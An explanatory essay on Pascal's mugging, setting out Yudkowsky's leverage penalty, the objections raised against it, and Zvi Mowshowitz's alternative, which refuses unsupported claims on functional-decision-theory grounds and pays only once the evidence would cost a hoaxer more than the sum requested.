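# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Pascal's Muggle Pays" and the leverage penalty

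## Pascal's mugging and the leverage penalty

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory. A stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises, or threatens, to affect an astronomically large number of people. The puzzle is how an agent who weighs outcomes by their probability can justify keeping the money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, devised it in 2007. On 8 May 2013, he argued in *Pascal's Muggle* that such an agent needs a "leverage penalty", a prior probability that shrinks in proportion to the number of people the agent could affect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied on 16 December 2017 in *Pascal's Muggle Pays*, calling the penalty "a crude hack" and basing the refusal on the agent's choice of policy instead. Both writers would refuse a mugger who offered only his word and pay him five dollars once he tore a burning gap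 in the sky, but they disagree about what justifies the refusal.

### Numbers that outrun their complexity

An agent who maximises expected utility multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the act with the largest total. Suppose the agent also thinks that saving N people is N times as good as saving one. Then a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives is worth five lives, which is better than saving three for certain. The mugger chooses N and promises to save that many people. If the agent assigns probability p to the promise being true, the promise is worth pN lives, and the agent should pay whenever pN exceeds the good that five dollars would do elsewhere.

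Updating on evidence requires a prior, the probability an agent gives a hypothesis before seeing that evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. By Bayes's theorem, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio give the new odds. Yudkowsky measures both quantities in bits, where each bit is a factor of two. A hypothesis with a prior of 2^-20 needs a likelihood ratio of about 1,048,576 to reach even odds. Evidence that strong is common. Anyone who flips a coin twenty times and writes down the results ends up believing in a sequence that had less than a one-in-a-million chance beforehand.

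This literature usually takes its priors from Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its prior for every extra bit of length. The 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging* starts from a gap in this complexity penalty, which depends on a program's length but not on how much the program does when it runs. There, a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. By 2013 the stranger had become a benefactor who calls himself a Matrix Lord, says he runs our world and many others as simulations, and offers to save the people inside them for five dollars.

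Suppose the mugger offers to save a googol (10^100) lives. The complexity penalty can offset a number this large. "Matrix Lord" is a short phrase in English, but a program specifying the hypothesis would have to contain the laws of the higher universe and the state of mind that leads one of its inhabitants to make such offers. Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison with Thor, who is a worse explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations because a program for a god with a complete mind is much longer than a program for the equations. If the Matrix Lord takes more than about 332 bits to specify, his prior probability is below 2^-332, or roughly 10^-100, and his offer is worth less than one expected life.

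This reply fails for a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. The hypothesis would have to be roughly a googol bits long to offset a number that large. That is 10^20 times the number of atoms in the observable universe, and nobody thinks describing a Matrix Lord takes that many bits.

A googolplex is also tiny beside other numbers that short programs can compute. In Knuth's up-arrow notation, each operation repeats the one before. A single arrow is exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. A double arrow repeats exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. A triple arrow repeats the double arrow, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3^3^3^...) containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A very small program can compute this number, so the mugger can raise the stakes as far as he likes while the complexity penalty barely increases.

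What counts as a Pascal's mugging depends partly on the size of the numbers. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story for a journal, his mugger offered a quintillion (10^18) days of happiness. Yudkowsky thought this missed the difficulty, since he was quite willing to put the chance that a random stranger is a Matrix Lord below one in 10^18. An exponential penalty is outweighed only by numbers built with at least two exponentiations.

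Several commenters argued in 2007 that the remote possibilities might cancel, because paying could be as likely to kill 3↑↑↑3 people as to save them. Yudkowsky replies that nothing forces them to cancel exactly. The mugger's statement that he will save people is not exactly equal evidence for both hypotheses, and with 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even the smallest difference determines whether to pay.

The problem arises even without a mugger. An agent with this kind of prior already assigns a small probability to a hypothesis on which its most trivial action affects 3↑↑4 people, a smaller probability to one on which it affects 3↑↑5, and so on. Each hypothesis carries more weight in the expected utility sum than the last, so the sum never converges.

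In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) proved a general version of this. His agent gives every computable hypothesis that fits its data a probability no lower than the value of some positive computable function. For such an agent, a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. If it is unbounded, the expected utility of any act the agent has yet to try is undefined. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the result from single acts to the policies of an agent that repeatedly interacts with its environment and values what it perceives. He listed several ways to avoid the problem and suggested that the simplest might be to bound the utility function. Yudkowsky changed the probabilities instead.

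### Hanson's reason

The leverage penalty goes back to a comment by the economist Robin Hanson on the 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. Other readers had proposed giving tiny priors to scenarios in which vast numbers of people come to harm. Yudkowsky rejected this, arguing that when the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, the number of people it would kill gave them no reason to expect that it couldn't. Hanson proposed assuming instead that such scenarios have a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. Yudkowsky welcomed the idea and supplied a reason for it, which was that if 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they cannot all have sole control over one another's existence.

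By 2013 Yudkowsky had turned this into a counting argument. He counts someone as solely responsible for an outcome when the causal chain behind it runs through no more than ten people's decisions, and he assumes that each person has at most ten occasions in life on which others decide their fate. Each person's fate is then decided by at most a hundred people. Since anyone who decides the fate of X people is one of the deciders for each of them, at most 100/X of the population can be in that position, and a randomly chosen agent has at most that probability of being in it. The tens are arbitrary, but their effect is negligible when X is 3↑↑↑3, so the prior is in effect 1/X. The argument assumes a finite population; for infinite ones, Yudkowsky suggests that the problem may lie with infinity itself.

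The leverage penalty makes it improbable that you are the person whose single decision affects all 3↑↑↑3 people, but it does not lower the probability that a universe with that many people exists.

The obvious worry is that the penalty must also forbid people on Earth from believing that the long-run future depends on them. Yudkowsky takes the universe at face value, with no aliens, about 10^80 atoms in the galaxies that our descendants could reach, and, on a very loose estimate, the equivalent of 10^80 centuries of life if things go well. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, each for no more than about a century. If their actions determine what happens to all the other life, the prior probability of being one of them is around 10^-68 (10^11 divided by 10^80, then multiplied by ten for the ten occasions).

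That is about 226 bits, which is easy to obtain. The eyes send the brain about a megabit every second, and a glance around an ordinary room provides experiences that, again at face value, only Earthlings have. Being important even for an Earthling takes only a little more evidence. If 10,000 people in all of history make a major contribution to some project that saves the galaxies, picking them out of 10^11 humans requires another factor of ten million, or about 23 bits.

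The leverage penalty is therefore a coherence requirement rather than a general instruction to be modest. An agent's experiences must be at least as rare as the influence it believes it has. They can be that rare when 10^80 lives are at stake, but not when 3↑↑↑3 are, because in a population of that size the people who hallucinate such a position by chance will vastly outnumber anyone who really occupies it.

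### The Muggle

In the Harry Potter novels, a Muggle is a person without magic, and Yudkowsky uses the name for someone whom no evidence could convince that magic exists. In his story, a mugger first offers, without evidence, to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. The Muggle declines, reasoning that the chance of having so much influence is about one in a googolplex. The mugger then provides evidence. His clothes turn into black robes with tiny galaxies twinkling in them, a gap edged with blue fire opens overhead, and people in the next street scream. The gap shows the mugger seated at a console, pointing to the green button that will save everyone he has promised to save.

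The Muggle still says no. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would require on the order of a googol bits of evidence, more than any human brain can take in. The chance that the brain's own neurons have rearranged themselves to fake the scene will also always be greater than one in a googolplex, so no display can favour the mugger's claim strongly enough. The Muggle grants that the man is a Matrix Lord but remains absolutely certain that he will not save a googolplex people, and the mugger shrugs and vanishes.

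The second half of the story is a stronger objection to the leverage penalty because it involves no mugger. A few days later, a colleague at the Muggle's physics institute presents simple equations that exactly fit petabytes of telescope data on dark energy. If the equations are true, our descendants will be able to use dark energy for computation and create around a googolplex people. Everyone now on Earth could then affect a googolplex people, since a war that wiped us out would prevent those lives. The leverage penalty assigns that a prior of one in a googolplex, which implies that the equations must be wrong.

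The colleague tries to rescue her theory by supposing that the effects of her own acts balance out exactly, so that they don't change whether that future comes about. The Muggle points out that only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so nobody's share of the responsibility could reasonably be less than about one part in ten trillion. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion makes no practical difference here, so a prior about personal influence ends up overruling well-confirmed physics.

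### Payment in proportion to evidence

Shortly before he published the post, Yudkowsky noticed that an agent need not believe the mugger in order to pay him. Let the prior be 1/N and let the evidence have likelihood ratio L, where L is far smaller than N. The updated probability is then about L/N. Since N lives are at stake, the expected gain from paying is

(L/N) × N = L lives,

and N has dropped out.

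In Yudkowsky's second version, the mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 lives. That morning, the agent would have put the chance of seeing the sky tear open at less than one in a billion, so the agent takes L to be at least 10^9. The probability that the mugger is honest remains "so tiny that God couldn't find it with an electron microscope", but paying is still worth a billion expected lives, so the agent hands over the five dollars.

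An offer of 3↑↑↑4 lives would have got the same response. The mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number, and only better evidence makes his offer more attractive. Yudkowsky very generously caps the strength of that evidence at 10^(10^26) to one, for a century of input at a megabit per second with an error rate of at least one in a trillion on each bit. That is far below 3↑↑↑3, so the agent could keep paying for a lifetime without ever believing the mugger's claim.

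Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is better behaviour than the Muggle's, but he found the reasoning "overly clever". It made him nervous that an agent could stare at a hole in the sky, barely change its beliefs, and hand over money while assigning a probability of only 10^9/3↑↑↑3 to the money doing any good. The repair also does little for the physicist, who could now act on the dark-energy equations to some degree but still could not believe them.

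### Evidence seen and evidence imagined

Yudkowsky says that he himself would refuse the bare offer and accept that this commits him to giving the mugger's claim a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3 or less. The mugger asks whether a fallible human could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong about only one. Yudkowsky agrees that he could not, but denies that this makes the mugger's claim in particular more probable. If it raised the probability of every arbitrary claim, the probabilities would add up to more than one.

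When the sky opens, Mowshowitz decides that his prior may well have been a mistake, rather than standing by it or multiplying it by a billion and carrying on. He offers to listen very carefully while the mugger explains what was wrong with it, and pays. He also asks whether an extra twenty dollars would get some other requests granted.

The mugger reasonably replies that all of that took place in a thought bubble, and the two of them are still standing in an alley under a normal sky. But if Yudkowsky would take the claim seriously after seeing evidence of at most 10^(10^26) to one, Bayes's theorem implies that he must already give it a probability of at least about one in 10^(10^26). That probability multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 is large enough that he ought to pay now, without any display.

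Yudkowsky admits that his position is incoherent and defends the incoherence as a consequence of finite computing power. He draws an analogy to mathematics. Someone who accepts a set of axioms but has no idea whether theorem X follows from them might give X a probability of 50%. Then a friend points out a lemma Y, which looks like a consequence of the axioms and leads directly to X. Now "X and Y" seems 90% likely. The two figures are inconsistent, since a conjunction cannot be more probable than one of its parts, but the sensible response is to discard the 50% estimate because it poorly reflected what the axioms implied.

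He treats astonishing evidence in the same way. An agent with well-calibrated priors should almost never see evidence favoring a claim by 10^10 to one if it had given that claim a probability of 10^-100 and the claim was specific enough to write down in advance. If it does, it should not simply update to 10^-90. It is more likely that the evidence is weaker than it looks or that the prior was wrong. The exception covers only evidence the agent has actually observed. Yudkowsky holds that a request to imagine a hole in the sky gives no reason to revise a prior, but critics have questioned the exception.

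### A prior for a machine

He also kept the complexity penalty, because under a leverage penalty alone the customer could haggle the price down without reducing the expected number of lives saved. The bare offer would have a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3, so five dollars would save one expected life, which is a pretty good bargain. But the mugger would also agree to save 3↑↑↑3/500 lives for a penny. That smaller claim has a probability of 500/3↑↑↑3, so the penny would also save one expected life.

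The same problem makes the sum over all hypotheses diverge. A 1/N chance of saving N lives adds one expected life to the total, a 1/(N+1) chance of saving N+1 lives adds another, and so on. Adding a complexity penalty shrinks the terms, so the total should converge. This is consistent with de Blanc's theorem, which assumes that the agent's probabilities stay above some positive computable function, because a prior that combines the two penalties does not meet this assumption.

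Because beliefs, including priors, ought to correspond to something, Yudkowsky asked what kind of reality would make this prior accurate. The best he could find was a version of the physicist Max Tegmark's multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists. Each universe would get a share of reality that halves with each additional bit in its program, and would divide that share among all its causal elements, so one element among 3↑↑↑3 would get 1/(3↑↑↑3) of it. He called what was being divided "magical reality fluid" to signal that he was confused about it. In the comments he explained that he was not endorsing this picture, which served mainly to show that the two penalties do not contradict each other.

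Yudkowsky wanted a prior that someone could program into an AI. A person can dismiss the mugger, but an AI, as he had written in *Pascal's Mugging*, "is its code", and if that code only multiplies and adds, the mugger's claim could outweigh the Earth in its calculations. In 2013 his best current idea was the combined penalty, together with some provision for rethinking priors after astonishing evidence. He conceded that the provision was "a tad underspecified". He could see no good alternative to some leverage penalty, though he thought a reader might well find flaws in his version within the hour. He first described the problem as "semi-open" and later edited that to "wide-open".

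## Objections to the leverage penalty

### Beliefs fitted to preferences

Mowshowitz refuses the mugger's offer when no evidence supports it, yet he puts the chance that the mugger is a Matrix Lord "much higher than five in a googolplex". If he multiplies that chance by a googolplex of lives, he should pay, and he admits that this looks like a contradiction. The leverage penalty would remove the contradiction by lowering the probability, but he doesn't believe the lower figure.

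Mowshowitz thinks the penalty exists because Yudkowsky took the utility function as given. When multiplying utilities by probabilities led to paying muggers, Yudkowsky could adjust only the probabilities, which is why Mowshowitz calls the result a crude hack. He also objects to the penalty's size. Because it cancels out the number of people affected, the agent cares no more about a chance to help a million people than about an equally well-supported chance to help a thousand. Mowshowitz discounts claims of great influence too, but he thinks it is a mistake not to get more excited as the calculated impact grows.

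A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* had made much the same complaint in 2013. On this commenter's reading, Yudkowsky held that the utility function was not "up for grabs", found that unbounded utilities kept the sums from converging, and changed the probabilities to make them converge. The commenter thought the probabilities were even less up for grabs. A utility function is meant to represent preferences, so it makes sense to revise one that recommends the wrong acts, but only considerations about how the world might be should change a probability.

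The same commenter suggested that the problem might be how the agent combines probabilities and payoffs. It could rank acts by their median outcome instead of their mean, which would make it ignore tiny chances of vast payoffs. But it would also ignore a 49% chance of one. For example, it would prefer a 51% chance of gaining one unit and a 49% chance of losing 3↑↑↑3 to a 51% chance of nothing and a 49% chance of gaining 3↑↑↑3. Mowshowitz later changed the decision procedure too, but in a different way.

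Another commenter called the penalty a "kludge" covering for two theories that fail either together or separately. Yudkowsky pointed in reply to his multiverse, in which both penalties would hold. When asked why decision theory should constrain physics, he said that the only constraint was that things converge, and that reality plausibly has to converge too. The multiverse shows only that the penalty is consistent, which is weak support, since many false beliefs would be true in some possible multiverse.

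Hanson's counting argument is a better defence because it doesn't involve utility. A third commenter compared it to a forecast that aliens will arrive next year and appoint a random human as Overlord of Earth. If the chance of that is 0.0000007%, each person's chance of becoming Overlord is that figure divided by the seven billion candidates, or 10^-18, whether or not they want the job. If the mugger's claim works the same way, the penalty is ordinary probability, and Mowshowitz is right only about why Yudkowsky looked for it.

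### Whether anyone holds the prior

AlexMennen, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued in a post on 14 December 2017 that nobody really gives the mugger a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3. Mowshowitz said that post finally got him to write his own, two days later.

One of AlexMennen's arguments uses a side bet. After the sky has opened, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, then X is also true, where X is a fairly unlikely proposition that you will later have a chance to bet on with somebody else. A sensible person would be very confused and bet cautiously, but would still feel that they had learned something about X. At good enough odds, they would take a bet on X that they would have turned down that morning.

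The agent who pays in proportion to the evidence cannot do this. It gives the mugger five dollars in case he is telling the truth, but otherwise treats him as a liar, because it puts the probability that he is honest at about 10^9/3↑↑↑3. His word supports X only if he is honest, so the agent's probability for X barely changes, certainly not enough to affect a bet of ordinary size.

The side bet would not work against Yudkowsky, because he would rethink his prior when the sky opened. AlexMennen's other argument, about calibration, is that someone who expects to rethink the prior in this way never held it.

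Let H be the mugger's claim and E the sky scene. For a coherent agent,

P(H) ≥ P(E) × P(H given E),

because the cases in which both are true are among the cases in which H is true. Suppose you would give the mugger one chance in a thousand after the sky scene, and you put the chance of ever seeing such a thing at around 10^-12. Your probability for his claim is then at least 10^-15 already, under a normal sky. Conversely, an agent who really started at 1/3↑↑↑3 should give a probability of at most 10^15/3↑↑↑3 to ever having good reason to move up to 10^-15.

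This is a more general form of the mugger's argument, and AlexMennen does not accept limited computing power as an answer to it. Yudkowsky's mathematical analogy counts against that answer, because in the analogy just thinking of lemma Y changes the probability of theorem X. Thinking about the sky scene should likewise change the prior, and Yudkowsky has already thought about it in some detail.

The inequality applies even though Yudkowsky can't yet hear the mugger's explanation of where his prior went wrong. It depends only on the chance that he will revise the prior and the size of that revision, and he treats neither as remotely close to 1/3↑↑↑3.

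His other reason was that the probabilities must not add up to more than one. AlexMennen replies that complexity priors already sum to one, and that a human can consider far fewer than 10^(10^26) mutually exclusive hypotheses. Nobody therefore has to assign any of them a probability below one in 10^(10^26) to keep the sum within one, and AlexMennen suggests that figure as a rough floor for any empirical claim. Limited computing power is a poor excuse for someone who has already thought about torn skies, though it can excuse someone who never has.

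AlexMennen also asks what assigning a claim a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 would mean in practice. For stakes of a familiar size, it means expecting to act as if the claim were false no matter what one sees. Someone who would abandon that probability after seeing astonishing evidence for one afternoon doesn't expect this, and so doesn't really assign the claim that probability.

AlexMennen concludes that people refuse to pay the mugger because their utility is bounded. Mowshowitz, in a comment under his own post, accepts that limited computing power permits some inconsistency, but he raises his probability for the mugger's claim much sooner than Yudkowsky does. Before any mugger appears, that probability may be as low as the penalty requires. Once someone makes the claim, it jumps to a number he can write with a single up-arrow, and after the sky opens he can write it without exponents. He still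 refuses until he sees the sky open, so something other than disbelief has to explain his refusal.

### Cases outside the count

Even for an agent who could believe it, the penalty works only if the counting argument covers every offer a mugger might make. Commenting on *Pascal's Muggle*, Hanson agreed that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, but he expected people to propose more scenarios that would upset the solution. He also said Yudkowsky had "not at all misunderstood" his old suggestion, though he hadn't thought about it very much at the time.

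One commenter imagined a Matrix Lord who runs simulations of human civilisation one after another and makes an offer to a few people in each. Anyone who pays five dollars prevents one dust speck from entering one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion has this much influence, however long the series runs, so only about 30 bits of evidence are needed to establish that you are one of them. The counting argument rests on the assumption that others decide a person's fate on at most ten occasions, but in this example an enormous number of earlier decisions affect every simulation.

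This case is weaker than it looks, because the specks accumulate. If nearly everyone refuses, as the commenter supposes, then after a googolplex simulations each new one would be due about a googolplex specks, far more than its inhabitants' eyes could hold. The Lord couldn't carry out most of his threats, so most refusals would do no harm. Mowshowitz uses a similar limit in his comment, saying that the people who might receive such offers can reasonably expect to do no more than one life's worth of good each, on average. He doesn't regard this as a hard limit, and he admits he keeps feeling tempted by "an obvious leverage penalty".

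Other cases replace the N people at stake with something else. In 2007 Michael Vassar pointed out that the mugger could threaten to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. A commenter in 2013 asked about an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that paperclips don't think. The counting argument assumes that you could have been any of the N people, but you could hardly have been a paperclip. Others suggested 3↑↑↑3 years of suffering for one person, or a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as an ordinary one.

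Yudkowsky answered by counting causal nodes, the elements in a network of causes and effects, instead of people. Paperclips and extra years of life both take up nodes, and only a tiny fraction of all nodes can be in a unique position to affect the rest. He doubted that anyone could give him the moment of pleasure without a brain of 3↑↑↑3 atoms to run it on. The commenter who had asked about paperclips agreed that this was probably general enough.

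Dividing by seven billion made sense in the Overlord example because every human was a candidate. The argument is harder to interpret with causal nodes, because it is much less clear what it means to be a candidate for one. Even the moments of one person's life are not obviously interchangeable. As one commenter noted, the Yudkowsky of 2013 remembers being the Yudkowsky of 2012, but not vice versa.

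The case that troubled Yudkowsky most involved computers of unlimited power. Suppose people can build such computers and use them to run any number of happy lives, and everyone inside sees a floating tag saying they are in a simulation. Suppose also that the universe is too small to contain many brains that hallucinate a life like yours by chance. If you see no tag, you can conclude that you are one of the very few people outside the computers, and this evidence is strong enough to overcome a leverage penalty of any size.

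Yudkowsky first replied that such a huge update would be perfectly reasonable, given the equally huge likelihood ratio. The commenter answered that almost any action would then have enormous expected value, because this kind of universe is unlikely but not infinitesimally unlikely. "That does sound like a problem," Yudkowsky wrote. He hadn't considered that a finite set of axioms could provide unlimited evidence about a person's exact situation. This objection is more damaging than the dust specks, because it meets the penalty's own requirement that an agent's experiences be as rare as its influence.

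### Self-sampling and self-indication

Even in the simple case of N people, whether the factor of 1/N follows depends on what you should infer from being the person you are. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of a reference class of observers in the actual world. Under the self-indication assumption, you also weight each possible world by the number of observers in it that you might be.

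Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with a single inhabitant and one with two, and you know only that you exist. The self-sampling assumption leaves the odds even, while the self-indication assumption makes the two-person world twice as likely as the other.

Now suppose that the large world has 100 people, and an honest Matrix Lord approaches one of them about the fate of the others. The small world has one person, and a liar approaches him. The two worlds are equally likely beforehand, and a mugger has just approached you. Under self-sampling, this had a 1/100 chance of happening to you in the large world and was certain in the small one, so the odds that he is honest are 1 to 100. With N people, the odds would be 1 to N, which is the leverage penalty. Under self-indication, the large world starts with 100 times the weight because it has 100 times as many people, which cancels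 the 1/100 and makes the odds even.

The two assumptions sometimes agree. If we replace the small world with another world of 100 people, in which liars approach ten of them, both assumptions give odds of 1 to 10 that your mugger is honest. If the rival world has 3↑↑↑3 people and even one in ten billion of them meets a liar, an honest mugger becomes about as improbable as Yudkowsky wanted. The size of the penalty under self-indication therefore depends on which other large worlds the agent takes seriously.

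Yudkowsky's argument asks about an agent selected at random from all agents in reality, which is a form of self-sampling. One commenter described his final proposal as equivalent to self-sampling with all causal nodes as the reference class, and worked out what it would imply. If a world's program is k bits long and runs for t steps, and n of those steps belong to observers with your evidence, the probability that you are in that world is proportional to

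2^-k × n/t.

The ratio n/t measures the density of observers like you in a world. The proposal therefore favours worlds full of computers simulating people like us over sparse ones like the universe we seem to see. Yudkowsky had worried that his prior might imply something crazy about anthropic problems, and this is plausibly such an implication.

Another commenter pointed out that Hanson accepts self-indication. He would therefore give a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of him more weight in proportion to the number of copies. He would give no extra weight to a world where a single copy of him has power over 3↑↑↑↑3 different creatures, but he would also have no reason to divide its probability by the number of creatures.

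In a follow-up post, AlexMennen argued that the agent in Pascal's mugging ought to bet as self-indication recommends. Suppose everyone in the earlier example, with its one-person and two-person worlds, bets on which world is real. An agent who values everyone's winnings equally should risk up to two dollars to win one on the two-person world, because two people collect if the bet is right. The agent in Pascal's mugging adds up lives in the same way, so the values that make the mugger's offer tempting are also a reason to reject the assumption that gave the penalty its factor of 1/N.

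## Mowshowitz's policy of refusing the claim and paying after the evidence

### What the display changes

Mowshowitz refuses the mugger's offer when it comes without evidence because paying would encourage people to lie. Anyone can claim to be a Matrix Lord, so if he paid for the claim alone, the mugger could profit by lying, and so could others who tried the same story on him or on anyone who reasons as he does. He considers these other liars the more important danger.

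Mowshowitz pays once the sky opens, although he still thinks he is probably dreaming, hypnotised or "nuts". The chance that the mugger is genuine has gone up, but by his own estimate it was already high enough to make the offer worth more than five dollars. He pays now because a liar can no longer profit. The display cost more than five dollars, and anyone capable of it has easier ways to get money, so paying the mugger gives nobody else a reason to try.

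Hypnosis doesn't seem to undermine this argument. A hypnotist might easily fake a torn sky, but someone with that much control over another person's mind could simply take the wallet. If the whole thing is a dream, refusing saves nothing because the five dollars aren't real either.

A genuine Matrix Lord might also lie. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the Matrix Lord says he wants a video of the encounter for a decision theory conference. Mowshowitz grants that the mugger could just want the data, or be trying to win a bet with another Matrix Lord, and have no intention of saving anyone, but he thinks it would be silly to refuse for that reason. He adds that the show was worth more than five dollars as entertainment, and worth it again as a story to tell. That is a good reason to pay, but it would apply equally to a street magician, so the scene would be a cleaner test if the mugger had asked for a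 painful sum.

The incentives can be put into a formula. If an imitator asks for five dollars, p is the chance that his target pays, and c is what it costs him to make the claim convincing, then his average gain per attempt is

5p − c dollars.

As an invented example, suppose making the bare claim takes ten cents' worth of the imitator's time. If half the people he approaches pay, he makes $2.40 per attempt. If one in a hundred pays, he loses five cents per attempt. He breaks even at one in fifty, so he can profit even if only a fairly small minority pay.

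If faking the sky scene costs a million dollars, the imitator loses $999,995 even when the target is certain to pay. An imitator profits only if the cost per target, c, is less than 5p, where p is the probability that the target pays. Since p cannot exceed one, no imitator profits from a display that costs more than five dollars per target.

Under the formula, paying is justified only if the display would cost a hoaxer more than the sum requested, so a million-dollar display would not justify handing over two million. The cost also has to be divided by the number of people asked to pay. A hoaxer who spent a million dollars to show 300,000 people the same gap in the sky, and collected five dollars from each, would make a profit of half a million dollars. In Yudkowsky's story, people in the next street can also see the gap, but the mugger asks only one person for money.

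One of Mowshowitz's commenters thought the probabilities mattered as well. When a poorly dressed stranger walks up to you, you roughly expect an outlandish story and a request for money, so hearing them does little to rule out an ordinary liar. A hole in the sky rules one out almost completely. The two explanations are compatible, because liars rarely produce a display that is too hard for them to fake.

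### Choosing for everyone who reasons the same way

Mowshowitz bases this approach on functional decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent that treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome. An agent following causal decision theory, one of the two standard alternatives, chooses the physical act that would cause the best outcome.

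Causal and functional decision theory disagree about a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who reason identically but sit in separate rooms. Each twin receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist reasons that her choice cannot affect her twin's and that defecting always earns her an extra $1,000. She defects, her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. A functional decision theorist reasons that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, so she cooperates, and each gets $1,000,000.

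The same reasoning applies when the second copy exists only as somebody's prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but both must give the same answer to the same sum. The reasoning does not apply to a mere correlation. In one of their examples, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself does no harm. Functional decision theorists smoke, because the lesion contains no model of their decision and would be there whatever they chose.

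Mowshowitz gives the example of armed robbery. Muggers carry guns rather than bananas mostly because people are far more likely to hand cash to someone holding a gun. If people paid muggers who held bananas, muggers would use bananas. The mugger picks his weapon by predicting how victims will respond, so the way victims make decisions influences the robbery before it starts.

The banana example illustrates the dependence but doesn't distinguish the two theories, since a causal decision theorist would also refuse to pay a man with a banana. The theories give different answers when paying looks worthwhile for this one encounter. Someone who considers only what this five dollars will cause multiplies a small chance by a googolplex of lives and pays, whereas a person choosing a policy also counts the liars who turn up because people like him pay.

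Voting shows the same contrast. A single vote almost never decides an election, and Mowshowitz complains about economists and philosophers who berate people for voting anyway. He answers that the decision to vote affects more than one ballot. It also affects whether there are reasonable candidates to vote for, presumably because parties choose candidates with likely voters in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that agents who follow their theory form successful voting coalitions.

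He extends the point to charity, the case closest to the mugging. Donors who ask only what their marginal dollar will buy give charities a reason to arrange "mysterious funding shortfalls", in which an attractive project will go ahead only if the donor pays. Each donor's calculation may be correct given the shortfall, but the shortfall exists because donors calculate that way.

A causal decision theorist could accept this reasoning when paying one mugger tells others that you are an easy target, because the resulting losses are an ordinary consequence of paying. Functional decision theory adds something when the encounter is private and will never happen again, because the mugger may have approached you only after predicting that you would pay. This matters only if his prediction depends on how people like you decide. A mugger who approaches strangers at random, without any idea of what works,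 is more like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, because his approach doesn't depend on how you decide.

### Bets that somebody else designed

Under a policy of refusing, Mowshowitz still declines a bet that looks favourable by his own probabilities. He defends this by comparing the agent to a trader. People with inconsistent probabilities are vulnerable to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

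An example is the person in Yudkowsky's mathematical analogy, who gave theorem X 50% but "X and Y" 90%. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if X is true, and another pays a dollar if X and Y are both true. If he acts on both figures, he will sell the first ticket for 50 cents and buy the second for 90 cents. He is then 40 cents down and cannot recover it, because whenever the ticket he bought pays him a dollar, he owes a dollar on the one he sold.

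Nobody has enough computing power to remove every inconsistency of this kind, so Mowshowitz concludes that an agent should not accept every bet at its own odds. Anyone who does so without updating will eventually be Dutch booked. A trader treats another person's eagerness to bet as information, since that person may know something or have spotted an inconsistency. Mowshowitz thinks people are hard to Dutch book because they are reluctant to trade at all. He suggests that status quo bias, the tendency to leave things as they are, can be thought of as an evolved protection against Dutch books.

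The comparison with trading justifies only part of the refusal. Somebody else did choose the terms of the mugger's bet, but a trader who distrusts an offer usually lowers his estimate of what it is worth. Mowshowitz still gives the Matrix Lord a probability easily high enough to make five dollars a good price, so his case against paying rests mainly on the imitators.

### Two replacements for the penalty

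Mowshowitz wants to keep two effects of the leverage penalty that he considers useful. One is that it avoids rewarding people for saying larger numbers. If the only support for a figure is that somebody stated it, the agent should treat 3↑↑↑3 and 3↑↑↑↑3 alike. This rule applies to decisions and does not require the larger claim to be correspondingly less probable. It is meant to stop people from exploiting the agent, which he considers far more important than the chance of meeting a Matrix Lord.

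The imitator's formula shows why the rule makes sense. It leaves out the number of lives because a liar can promise more lives as easily as fewer. If a larger number made people more likely to pay, every liar would name one, and the listener could not use the number to judge who was honest.

Mowshowitz says we can care much more about a chance to save 20,000 birds than 2,000, provided that we can verify the mathematics behind the figure. Numbers deserve less trust when someone designing a charity pamphlet picks them at will, or when we come up with them ourselves, since we can write down larger exponents if we have a reason to want a particular answer.

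The distinction handles Yudkowsky's physicist better than the leverage penalty did. The Muggle himself works out the figure of a googolplex future people from her equations, and other physicists can check his calculation and how well the equations fit the data. Mowshowitz's rule doesn't require them to reject the theory because the number is large.

The leverage penalty is also meant to discount apparent opportunities for enormous influence, and here Mowshowitz wants the agent to apply Bayes's rule properly. People encounter far more situations that seem to offer such influence than situations that do, so the appearance is weak evidence. He leaves the size of the discount open, calling it "a hard problem", and insists only that a larger calculated impact should still make an opportunity more exciting.

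Some invented figures show how both can be true. Suppose that for every project that really will help a million people, a hundred others look just as good and help nobody. A project that appears to help a million people then helps about 9,900 on average. Suppose also that among projects that appear to help a thousand people, only nine fail for each that succeeds. A project that appears to help a thousand people then helps a hundred on average. The larger project gets a much heavier discount but still helps about 99 times as many people on average. A leverage penalty proportional to the number of people would have made the two averages equal.

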